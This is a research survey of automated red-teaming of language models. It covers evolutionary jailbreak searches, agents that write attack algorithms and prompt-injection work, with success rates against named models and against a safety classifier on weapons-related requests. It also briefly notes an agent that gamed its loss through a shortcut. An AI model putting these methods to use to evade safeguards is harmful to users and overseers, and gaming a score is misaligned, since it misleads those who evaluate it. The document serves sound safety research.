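The experiment doesn't establish whether density-based grouping is better than grouping by leaders. Density-based grouping looks better, but the 95% intervals for its advantage run from −0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.315 with implication, and both include zero. The best prompts also became more alike as the search went on in every configuration, although speciation was meant to prevent this. Neither way of grouping consistently slowed the narrowing more than the other.

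The number of species was a poor guide to the search's score or to how well the prompts were grouped. With implication and density, nearly all the grouped prompts belonged to a single species, yet the search tied for the highest score. In a separate test on a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts, 81% of the prompts that this combination grouped were off-topic for their species, compared with 1.7% for embeddings and density.

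Speciation therefore requires choosing a similarity measure instead of axes, and this choice can affect the results just as much. Among the prompts scoring 0.9 or more, the search with embeddings and density had 21 species covering 20 starting topics. The search with implication and density had 70 ungrouped prompts from only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from the same starting prompt.

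## How much comes from the evolutionary search and how much from the language model?

In most recent evolutionary attacks, a language model writes the variants, so a success could be due to either the model or the search around it. The model contributes knowledge of published attacks, the ability to rewrite a prompt without turning it into gibberish, and some ability to identify why an attempt failed. The search keeps a record of earlier attempts, selects which ones to build on and, in some methods, rewards attempts that differ from the others.

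Selection should help when a prompt with only some of the features an attack needs already scores higher. Suppose an attack needs two unusual features, and each appears independently in 1% of the prompts a model writes. Both appear together in one prompt out of 10,000, so repeated sampling takes 10,000 tries on average. If a prompt with one feature scores higher, a search can keep that prompt and vary the rest. It needs about 50 tries to find either feature and another 100 to find the other.

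But if the model has read about this kind of attack and uses both features together in one prompt out of 20, plain repetition takes only 20 tries on average, and the search adds almost nothing. How much the search adds therefore depends on how good the model already is.

Researchers try to separate the effects of the search and the model in two ways. They remove part of the system and run it again, which is called an ablation, or they have the same model write as many independent attempts as the search made and keep the best. The number of attempts has to match because extra attempts alone can improve the best result.

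### Evolving whole red-teaming systems

*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves complete red-teaming systems. Each system is a program that takes a forbidden request, writes prompts, sends them to the target and reads the judge's scores. GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier systems and their success rates, then writes three new ones. The search tries each on 16 HarmBench requests, tests the best on 50, and adds it to the archive. It repeats this process for ten generations.

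The archive starts with two human-designed methods. Self-Refine revises an attempt in response to feedback. The second, Adversarial Reasoning, is a strong published attack that the researchers adapted to use the judge's confidence as a graded score. New systems can also check a list of prompts that have already failed.

The table gives the share of HarmBench requests on which each method succeeded. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

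| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36% | 62% | 83% |
| PAIR | – | 75% | 47% |
| Self-Refine | 4% | 14% | 58% |

The search took six generations to reach its result on Llama 2, four on Llama 3 and two on Qwen3. All three are small open models, so Yuan and colleagues also tested the finished systems on larger commercial models, without evolving them further. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries per success.

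| New target | System evolved against Llama 2 | System evolved against Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% / 94 | 70% / 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% / 221 | 44% / 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 45 | 90% / 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% / 46 | 96% / 20 |
| Qwen3-Max | 96% / 167 | 90% / 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% / 957 | 54% / 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% / 736 | 44% / 53 |

Newer models have replaced most of these targets, but the transfer is still impressive for systems evolved only on small models. The systems query each new target and respond to the scores rather than reusing a fixed set of prompts, so a system can succeed partly by making many queries. Against Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system evolved on Llama 2 used 17 times as many queries per success as the other system, but its success rate was only six percentage points higher.

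### What AgenticRed's ablations show

Yuan and colleagues ran four ablations with Llama 2 as the target.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 replaces GPT-5 as the designer | Slightly better than the starting archive, far below the original result |
| The archive starts without the adapted version of Adversarial Reasoning | No improvement after the second generation |
| The designer writes one system per generation instead of three | Best score 6% lower |
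| A weaker model, Vicuna 13B, writes the prompts | Lower success rate, but still above Adversarial Reasoning and AutoDAN-Turbo |

The choice of language model as designer mattered a great deal. Yuan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's systems made much less use of ideas from earlier research than GPT-5's did. The search procedure was the same for both models, so it couldn't make up for ideas that the designer lacked or didn't use.

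The result for the weaker archive points to a third contributor, the people who wrote the starting methods. Having a good example to build on helped GPT-5 more than being free to invent one. It still had the tools to build something like Adversarial Reasoning, and by the second generation it had built a similar mechanism. But its systems relied heavily on mutating prompts at first, and they never became as robust.

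The third ablation should measure evolutionary selection, but it changes two things at once. With one system per generation, the search has nothing to select from and tries only 10 designs instead of 30. The best of 30 designs would probably beat the best of 10 even if the search picked its survivors at random. The difference is also small, just three requests if the 6% means six percentage points on the 50-request test. This experiment therefore can't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that explicit selection is important.

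An early trial has a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues first used Meta Agent Search, the general method that AgenticRed builds on, without giving the systems any way to query the target or the judge. The three systems it designed succeeded on 0% to 2% of requests. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the missing feedback, which is plausible, but the designer was GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than GPT-5, and that could also explain the result.

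### The same ideas in every generation

AgenticRed's designs were also repetitive. In the ten generations against Llama 2, all ten systems used attack templates, mutation and crossover, and eight used a technique for suppressing refusals. Yuan and colleagues call this mode collapse. They say GPT-5, the designer, keeps returning to the same approaches because it was trained on existing red-teaming research.

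The mutation and crossover in that list are part of the designs. GPT-5 wrote attack programs that each ran a small evolutionary search over prompts, which no person had programmed. Part of the apparent contribution of evolutionary search therefore comes from the language model, which had learned that evolutionary search is a standard technique.

A search can counter repetition if its score rewards variety. In another version of AgenticRed, Yuan and colleagues scored each system by how much its successful prompts differed in meaning from earlier successes. The successful prompts became more varied with each generation, but the mode collapse was in the programs that write the prompts.

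### Requests that fall before evolution begins

In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measure more directly how much a search adds, because they recorded how many queries each success took. Their method evolves prompts, using a small open model, Mistral 7B, to write the variants. The method normally starts with 24 prompts, sends them all to the target, and evolves them only if none succeeds.

These records cover 211 requests across five test runs. The search succeeded on all of them, with a median of 24 queries, so more than half succeeded in the first batch, including all 20 requests put to Grok 3 Mini. The average was much higher, at 161 queries, because a few requests needed far more, one of them 5,589. Evolution contributed on that minority of difficult requests.

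The language model wasn't solely responsible for the first batch, however. In most runs, up to eight of the 24 prompts came from the search's memory of attacks that had worked on earlier requests, though no prompt had yet evolved in response to the new request.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also removed parts of the method one at a time. These runs started without stored attacks and had a limit of 100 rounds per request. The table gives the share of 50 requests on which each version succeeded.

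| Version | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 98% |
| Without classifying refusals and suggesting responses | 100% | 94% |
| Without combining several prompts | 90% | 90% |
| With strategies picked at random | 88% | 90% |
| Without guaranteed survival for the best prompts | 90% | 94% |

Three of the four parts seem to help, but the evidence is thin. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each version once, and no single comparison was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing. A test of all five versions together was significant for GPT-4o mini but not for Llama. A language model combines the prompts, so even the row for that step doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

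Analyzing the refusals made no measurable difference. Kang and colleagues found that better explanations of failure did help, but they were attacking agents, whose failures are harder to interpret than a chatbot's refusal.

Every version in the table is still an evolutionary search, and even the worst succeeded on 88% of requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test the alternative in which Mistral 7B keeps writing new prompts, without an evolutionary search, until the queries run out. They did replace Mistral 7B with a 24-billion-parameter model, and both versions succeeded on every request. This doesn't mean that the choice of model is unimportant, because a search that continues until it succeeds will make most differences between models hard to see.

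### Plain sampling on mathematical and programming problems

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes the missing comparison, though outside red-teaming. It compares simpler methods with evolutionary systems that use a language model to improve computer programs. The simplest method asks the model for a program many times, independently, and keeps the best. A sequential version works in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without crashing. It uses scores only to pick the final winner.

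They compared both simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Sakana AI, on nine mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. They also compared the methods on designing algorithms for hard optimisation problems, where each method wrote 50 programs. In a third test, on machine learning competitions, each method had 24 hours and the evolutionary system was a specialised one called AIDE. The table shows the number of problems on which each simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system.

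| Task | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation algorithms | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine learning competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The sequential version was competitive with the evolutionary search in every setting, which suggests that letting the model see earlier programs was useful and that selecting them by score added little. Independent sampling was clearly worse in the machine learning competitions, so sampling repeatedly isn't always enough.

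Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so luck could account for some of the results. Poor configuration of ShinkaEvolve is a less likely explanation, because Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI and one of ShinkaEvolve's creators helped with the runs. The budgets were small but at least as large as usual for these tasks.

The setup of the problem made a larger difference than the choice of search method. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible upper bound on a certain quantity. All the methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider and more manageable class of functions. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the instructions also had a big effect.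 ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

In AgenticRed, people let the systems query the target, gave them a graded score and picked the starting methods. If two attackers differ in these respects, we can learn little about their search algorithms by comparing them.

### When selection picks a lucky candidate

One experiment by Gideoni and colleagues is directly relevant to AgenticRed because it includes Meta Agent Search. The task was to design a scaffold for competition mathematics. A scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times and combines the answers. The search methods picked the scaffolds that scored best on one year's questions. On the next year's questions, those scaffolds lost more than ten points of accuracy, and a simple majority vote over several answers beat them all. Majority voting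 lost only about five points, so harder questions explain only part of the scaffolds' drop.

Much of the rest came from noise in the scores. Suppose three systems each succeed on 80% of requests in the long run, and a search tests each on 16 requests, as AgenticRed does. The highest of the three scores will be about 88% on average, and the search will keep that system even though it is no better than the others. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing, independent sampling found one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

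AgenticRed's results are not just luck of this kind, because the success rate also rose when Yuan and colleagues tested each generation's system on requests that the search had never used. But if the systems in a generation are close in quality, a trial on 16 requests will often fail to pick the best one, and selection then contributes little to the improvement.

### What changes late in a run

A search could also do well because of a few good early ideas, with later rounds making only small improvements. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recording every program in 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on mathematical and programming tasks. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

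For the mathematical tasks, researchers took programs from the middle of a run and changed only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method that tried 24 combinations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. In one case, evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while an earlier program scored 0.886 after tuning. Tuning costs far less than generating dozens more programs with a language model, so these late rounds were a poor use of money.

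The searches also reintroduced discarded code. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, usually only about five rounds before. This share grew during nearly every run. A search stores its old programs, but the model writing the next one may never be shown what was already tried and deleted.

Pelleriti and colleagues also sorted the changes by type. The model most often adjusted numerical settings. It changed a program's overall structure or efficiency much less often, though those changes were more likely to raise the score. The winning programs were only about four to six steps from the starting program, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not produce a winner.

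Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when the search had reached a new best score and each time gave a model exactly the same input ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the score. The search had evidently given the model useful material, which it could turn into a good program in more than one way. This is some evidence that the search contributes more than luck.

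Unlike in red-teaming, a program can calculate the score exactly in these tasks. Most prompts also lack numerical settings to tune, although an attack program like AgenticRed's has them.

### A genetic algorithm that outscored the language model

Evolutionary attacks on language models have also worked without a language model to write the variants. A study of quantum computing shows that evolutionary search can be powerful but also misleading. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) looked for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect information by spreading it over many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. A good code protects many logical qubits, or units of information, and has a large distance, the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the information without detection.

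Their main system used language models to evolve programs that generate codes. For comparison, they ran a conventional genetic algorithm on the same kind of program, with mutations such as changing a number or copying a block of the program. A second genetic algorithm worked directly on the numbers that define a code. The score in the table is the sum of the largest numbers of logical qubits found at each of eight sizes.

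| Method | Codes evaluated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm on the numbers | 80,000 | 703 |
| Language model on programs | 213,216 | 704 |
| Genetic algorithm on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |

The genetic algorithm on programs scored 47% higher than the language model and evaluated far fewer codes. But the codes behind its score all had a distance of 2 or less, so they couldn't correct a single error. The language model's best codes included a useful one with 16 logical qubits and a distance of 12.

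The two searches received different information about distance, so the comparison does not show that the language model understood the goal better. The language model's search received estimates of distance, though some were up to 12 times too high. The genetic algorithm received no information about distance and maximised exactly the score it was given. The score in the table also ignores distance. Cruz-Benito and colleagues point out these differences and warn against reading much into the comparison. At two of the eight sizes, the genetic algorithm that worked on the numbers found codes with distances of 4 to 6 where the language model had failed.

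The experiment shows that a search without a language model can be very efficient when the score is exact and takes little computation. Red-teaming scores usually meet neither condition, because each one requires a reply from the target and a verdict from a judge that can be wrong.

### Mixing several language models

If a single model keeps returning to the same ideas, a better archive may not help, because the search can only store what the model writes. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested whether using different models could supply more variety. The task was Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The search used MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming, with a grid based on how the programs behave.

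The study compared three arrangements with almost the same total number of calls to language models. In the first, one model worked alone. In the second, four copies of a model each ran their own search and exchanged their best programs after every round. The third was the same as the second but used four different models: GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The single model filled 63.0% of the grid, the four copies together filled 59.0%, and the four different models filled 80.6%. Running several searches in parallel therefore didn't increase coverage, but using different models did. This may be because the different models sent each other more programs that filled new cells. When the models were different, 42% to 48% of the programs that a search received from the others landed in cells it hadn't filled, compared with 9% to 35% for copies of the same model.

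The best programs from the mixed group also did better than the best from four copies of one model when tested against a set of human-written programs, but the margins of error overlap for three of the four models. The evidence that the mixed group produces more varied programs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better ones.

Cruz-Benito and colleagues had less success with mixing models. A run with three models and a population of 100 programs found no codes that their other runs had missed. With the same models and a population of 1,000, they found 145 codes that a single model hadn't. A small population may not preserve the variety that several models produce. But the larger run also lasted twice as many rounds, and the researchers don't conclude that mixing is useless in small populations generally.

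### How far this applies to red-teaming

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Alotaibi and Ahmed compare their search with plain sampling from the same model at an equal budget. Rainbow Teaming comes closer, with a test in which it outperformed a simpler version that wrote every prompt from scratch. That version still kept the best prompt in each cell, so the result supports building on earlier prompts but doesn't measure how much the whole search contributes.

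The results from mathematics and programming may not transfer to red-teaming, because they concern the single best program, while a red-teamer usually wants many different failures. A model that writes independent attempts can keep producing the same few ideas, and comparing best scores wouldn't reveal this.

Second, plain sampling works only if the model sometimes produces a good attempt unaided. Against a robust target it may almost never do so, and a search could then save thousands of tries, as in the example with two unusual features. But a search needs graded scores, and Mitra's search against Claude 3.5 Sonnet stalled because its attempts all scored alike.

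The red-teaming evidence so far is strongest for the designing model and the starting methods, since AgenticRed did much worse with a different designer and stalled with a weaker archive. The evidence for evolutionary selection is weak, and results from other fields give reason to suspect that a simpler procedure would keep much of the gain. To test this, researchers could have GPT-5 write 30 systems independently of one another, each from AgenticRed's starting archive, choose the best with the same number of trials, and test it on new requests. If it also succeeded on about 96% of them, the ten generations of evolution would have added very little.

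## Can an agent do the research itself, from hypothesis to new attack method?

In AgenticRed, GPT-5 designed the attack programs, but a fixed procedure determined how many it wrote and which ones were kept. A research agent, which is a language model with tools, takes over more of this work. It reads earlier results, proposes a change, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the outcome to choose its next step. It can repeat this cycle hundreds of times without human intervention.

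The best-known version of this loop is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy had a coding agent look for ways to train a small language model faster. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

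One analyst quoted by Kahn reduces the method to a single file the agent may edit, a single measure it tries to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The time limit keeps the experiments comparable, and an agent that can edit only one file can't rewrite the code that scores it.

Critics told Karpathy that this was just AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that large companies had used for years. AutoML usually chooses its next trial by random variation or an evolutionary algorithm. Karpathy replied that an agent is far more powerful because it can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. He also argued that agents could improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Attack success is often such a measure, and within weeks researchers were applying the loop to attacks.

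### Breaking published defences

A year earlier, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) had tested whether agents could do one part of a security researcher's job. The agent receives the code of a defence meant to stop altered images from fooling a classifier. It must write a program that alters 1,000 images, within a set limit, so that the classifier gets them wrong. The defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level. Security researchers write papers about exactly this task, and a program can check the result, so no judge is needed.

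Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 51 use code from research projects, which is often messy and badly documented. The other 24 come from a self-study course whose designers rewrote published defences to be as easy to analyse as possible. The table gives the share of each kind that the agents broke.

| Attacker | Exercise versions | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
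| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Models' scores on the exercises were a poor guide to how well they did on the real task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor on the exercises but better on the research code.

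In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, Carlini and colleagues recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, managed a simple one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures happened before it had the gradients it needed to attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Some of the defences already had published breaks, but giving the agent the paper that described the break didn't significantly help.

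These were mostly engineering failures. The scores date from 2025, and current agents program much better, so they would probably score higher. But even a perfect score wouldn't require a new kind of attack, because an agent can break many of these defences by adapting a standard method to unfamiliar code.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) asked agents for new attack algorithms that would work on many requests and models. Like Greedy Coordinate Gradient, these algorithms use white-box access to search for strings of tokens that make a model produce a chosen output. The agent writes the search program, and the program finds the strings.

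The score is a loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to produce the chosen output. For an output of tokens t₁ to t_T, the loss is −Σ log p(tᵢ), where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to tᵢ given the input and the earlier tokens. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 0 would mean the model is certain to produce the output.

The agent starts with working code for 33 published algorithms and their results. In most experiments, the agent is Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. In each round, it studies the existing algorithms and results, writes a new algorithm, submits it for evaluation with a fixed amount of computing power, and reads the result. Each new algorithm is added to the collection so the agent can build on it later. At the end, the researchers test the algorithms on cases the agent has never seen.

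Their first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that developers can use to filter unsafe messages before they reach another model. The attacker tried to make it classify harmful requests as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of these, and the agent's best succeeded on 80%. A second, independent run produced an algorithm that reached 75%.

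These figures slightly overstate the agent's lead. Each is for the algorithm with the highest success rate on the test requests, and the agent had 100 attempts per run to produce one, compared with 33 earlier algorithms. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the lead. The two runs produced quite different algorithms with similar results, and both algorithms had a much lower loss on the test requests (0.23 and 0.37) than the best earlier method (0.91).

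An older conference abstract by Panfilov and colleagues reports that the agent's algorithm succeeded 40% of the time against the same target, compared with at most 10% for previous algorithms. The lead is around 30 percentage points in both versions, but the ratio is smaller in the newer one. There, the agent's algorithm succeeds 1.7 times as often as the best previous algorithm, compared with at least four times as often in the abstract.

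The researchers also ran a harder test, checking whether the algorithms would work on a model and a task that had not been used to develop them. The agent developed the algorithms by attacking three small open models, trying to make them output random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can only do well by searching better. The researchers then used the finished algorithms for prompt injections against MetaSecAlign 70B, the version of Llama trained to resist them. The best ones succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier algorithm succeeded in 82%, even after the researchers had tuned its settings.

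Nasr and colleagues had already broken this defence, and the injections in *Claudini* only had to make the model print one fixed word, which falls far short of making an agent leak a file. The transfer is impressive because an algorithm developed only on random tokens beat every earlier algorithm against a much larger, hardened model. An attacker would still need the target's weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to models that companies keep private.

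### Was it only parameter tuning?

*Claudini* allows a test of the complaint that autoresearch is AutoML under another name. Panfilov and colleagues took the 25 best earlier algorithms and tuned each with Optuna, a standard tool that uses past results to choose which settings to try next. The lowest loss in the 2,500 trials, 100 per algorithm, was 1.41. The agent went below that with its sixth algorithm, and by its 82nd it had reached a loss about ten times lower.

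Some of Optuna's later gains also came from overfitting. The loss kept falling on the cases used for tuning but stalled on held-out ones, while the agent's improvements carried over. For this problem, Karpathy was right that an agent can do more than a tuning tool. Optuna could change an algorithm's numerical settings but could not merge two algorithms, which the agent did repeatedly.

The result depended heavily on which model did the research. The table shows the loss on one of the small models for both development and held-out cases.

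| Researcher | Development cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| None (strongest earlier algorithm, tuned) | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| None (same algorithm, untuned) | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 did worse than plain tuning. The figure for GPT-5.5 excludes a shortcut the model found within eight attempts, which lowered the loss without improving the search algorithm.

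### What happens without the library

Panfilov and colleagues then cut the starting library to one method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, though Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could still use the internet. The best loss rose from 0.12 with the full library to 2.12 for Opus 4.6, and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5.

Judging by their size, these figures are probably averages per token. If so, a loss of 0.12 means the model gives each target token a probability of around 89%, and a loss of 2.12 means around 12%. An algorithm that reaches the lower loss will often produce a whole sequence of ten tokens, while one at the higher loss almost never will.

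Without the library, Opus 4.6 therefore did worse than Optuna, which only adjusted the settings of algorithms that people had written. Opus 4.6 searched online, found a relevant published method and used it, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the one algorithm it had. The researchers had to rewind GPT-5.5's run after it began borrowing from a Claude run on the same machines.

AgenticRed showed the same dependence when its archive started without a strong human method. The evidence here is clearer because both agents got much worse and internet access didn't make up for the loss. An agent that finds a paper still has to turn it into working code, whereas the library provided code that already worked, with scores that showed which ideas were worth pursuing.

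### Letting the agent change the whole program

In AUTORISE, the Microsoft system from April 2026, a coding agent edits an attack program. The system applies the loop to readable prompts and needs only black-box access. Gautam and colleagues start it with a program containing nine known attack techniques. In each cycle, the agent reads detailed results from the previous one, including which techniques worked on which targets and the judges' reasons for their decisions. It writes down a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, edits the program to test it, and runs the new version for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the score goes up and otherwise goes back to the previous version. It records what happened in a notebook that it can consult later.

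The score is 0.6 times the success rate plus 0.1 times each of four other measures: how varied the prompts are, how much they differ from those in recent cycles, how many categories of harm they cover, and how many targets they work on. An edit that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.06 to the score, so the agent could still reject it if the new prompts were much more repetitive.

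To test whether editing the program was worthwhile, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add new techniques, but only as written templates. The third could change anything in the program.

| What the agent could change | Average success rate, cycles 18–30 | Highest success rate |
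|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Numbers and templates | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| The whole program | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Adding templates clearly helped. The benefit of letting the agent edit the whole program is less clear, because that version and the one limited to templates reached almost the same peak. The agent limited to templates found very successful attacks but struggled to sustain that level. Each new template made its prompts more novel for only a cycle or two before they began to resemble each other again. The agent with full freedom kept finding new ways to build prompts, which matters to a tester who wants to keep finding different failures. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they tried this on only one target, and they present a single 30-cycle run of each version, so the exact gaps could easily change with another target or run.

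They also ran the full system twice to produce two sets of 200 attacks, one developed against four moderately robust models and the other against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Together, the runs took about 15 hours and cost $116 in model calls. The run against the moderately robust models produced 579 successful attacks for $41, or about 7 cents each. The run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which were harder to attack, produced 258 for $75, or about 29 cents each.

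On five models neither run had used, the set from the easier run succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the best existing collection. About half of that 17-point lead comes from GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of a model the run had attacked. On the other four models, the rates were 28.0% and 19.5%. The set from the harder run transferred better, succeeding about 34% of the time on those four. Neither set was very effective against GPT-5.2, where they succeeded 3.0% and 8.5% of the time.

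### How new are the new methods?

Panfilov and colleagues say they "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty" in what their agents wrote. Most of the progress came from merging parts of published algorithms and then adjusting numerical settings. In one run with 124 versions, at least 87 differed from an earlier version only in these settings, and the version with the lowest loss was one of 46 such variants of the same algorithm. Pelleriti and colleagues had found that evolutionary coding systems also tended to favor changing numbers. The few ideas that Panfilov and colleagues considered new were mostly about what to do when a search gets stuck. Their two best agents, from different companies, also arrived at the same idea.

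Much human research also consists of combining known parts, and nobody had found these combinations despite years of work. But such an agent will probably help a developer more with finding the strongest version of a known kind of attack than with discovering unknown kinds.

Panfilov and colleagues partly blame their own set-up. Their agent could test an idea only by running a complete attack and reading the result. A human researcher would check intermediate steps, examine a few failures closely and gradually develop an intuition for how the algorithm behaves. The team therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

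*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) also supports the view that the set-up matters. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stalled at very different scores, and more computing power didn't close the gap. Each run seemed to settle in its own small region of possible solutions. Papailiopoulos therefore periodically split the agent into several copies, which kept all the files but started with an empty conversation, and continued from whichever copy did best. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this raised the average normalised score by 66.0% over a single uninterrupted run and by 44.4% over the best of several independent runs, with the same computing power and without a better model. The higher scores don't establish that the restarted agents had more original ideas, since they could also come from combining known ideas more successfully.

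In AUTORISE's run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the nine starting techniques succeeded 1–2% of the time, and 97% of the successful attacks used two techniques that the agent had added. Gautam and colleagues describe the two techniques as inventions. But the agent's instructions contained a list of attack techniques and some hints about frontier models, so here too it's hard to say how much the agent came up with itself.

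A more direct test of originality is to withhold an idea and see whether an agent can find one as good. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as useful as one from a paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but the result fits the *Claudini* runs, where agents did well with a library of good ideas and much worse without one.

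### Who chooses the problem?

In both *Claudini* and AUTORISE, people made the most important choices before the agent started: the type of attack, the targets and the score. In *Claudini*, they also decided when to move to another model, and told GPT-5.5 to stop using its shortcut. A fully independent agent would have to make such choices itself, which requires judging whether an idea is worth pursuing before anyone has tested it.

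Current models seem to be poor at judging safety research proposals. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so 60% is weak evidence of any skill. Newer models have evidently not improved at this task, despite progress in other areas. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three of them, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

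Evidence from political science is similar. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention other analyses that argue AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The disagreement may partly be about what to measure, because choosing the next experiment in a defined project is easier than choosing the project.

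Epoch AI tested models on the broader work of a researcher by giving them tasks that its own staff do and grading the results by the same standards. In the November 2026 round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, tended to stick with their first attempt, and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide which of its results to keep.

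The most encouraging result comes from a project with an easily measured goal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, covers defence instead of attack. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known problems in small models, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and used the model's scores on safety benchmarks to decide what to try next.

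The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with Petri, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did less well. Eight hours is short for a research project, so the comparison is better evidence of what agents can do with limited resources than of whether agents or people have better ideas in the long run.

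Giving the agents the human researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results, even though the human library in *Claudini* made an enormous difference. The agents in this project could already draw on years of human work by reading the literature, so a few more ideas, each from a day's thought, would add little. The *Claudini* library also contained working code and a score for each algorithm, not just ideas.

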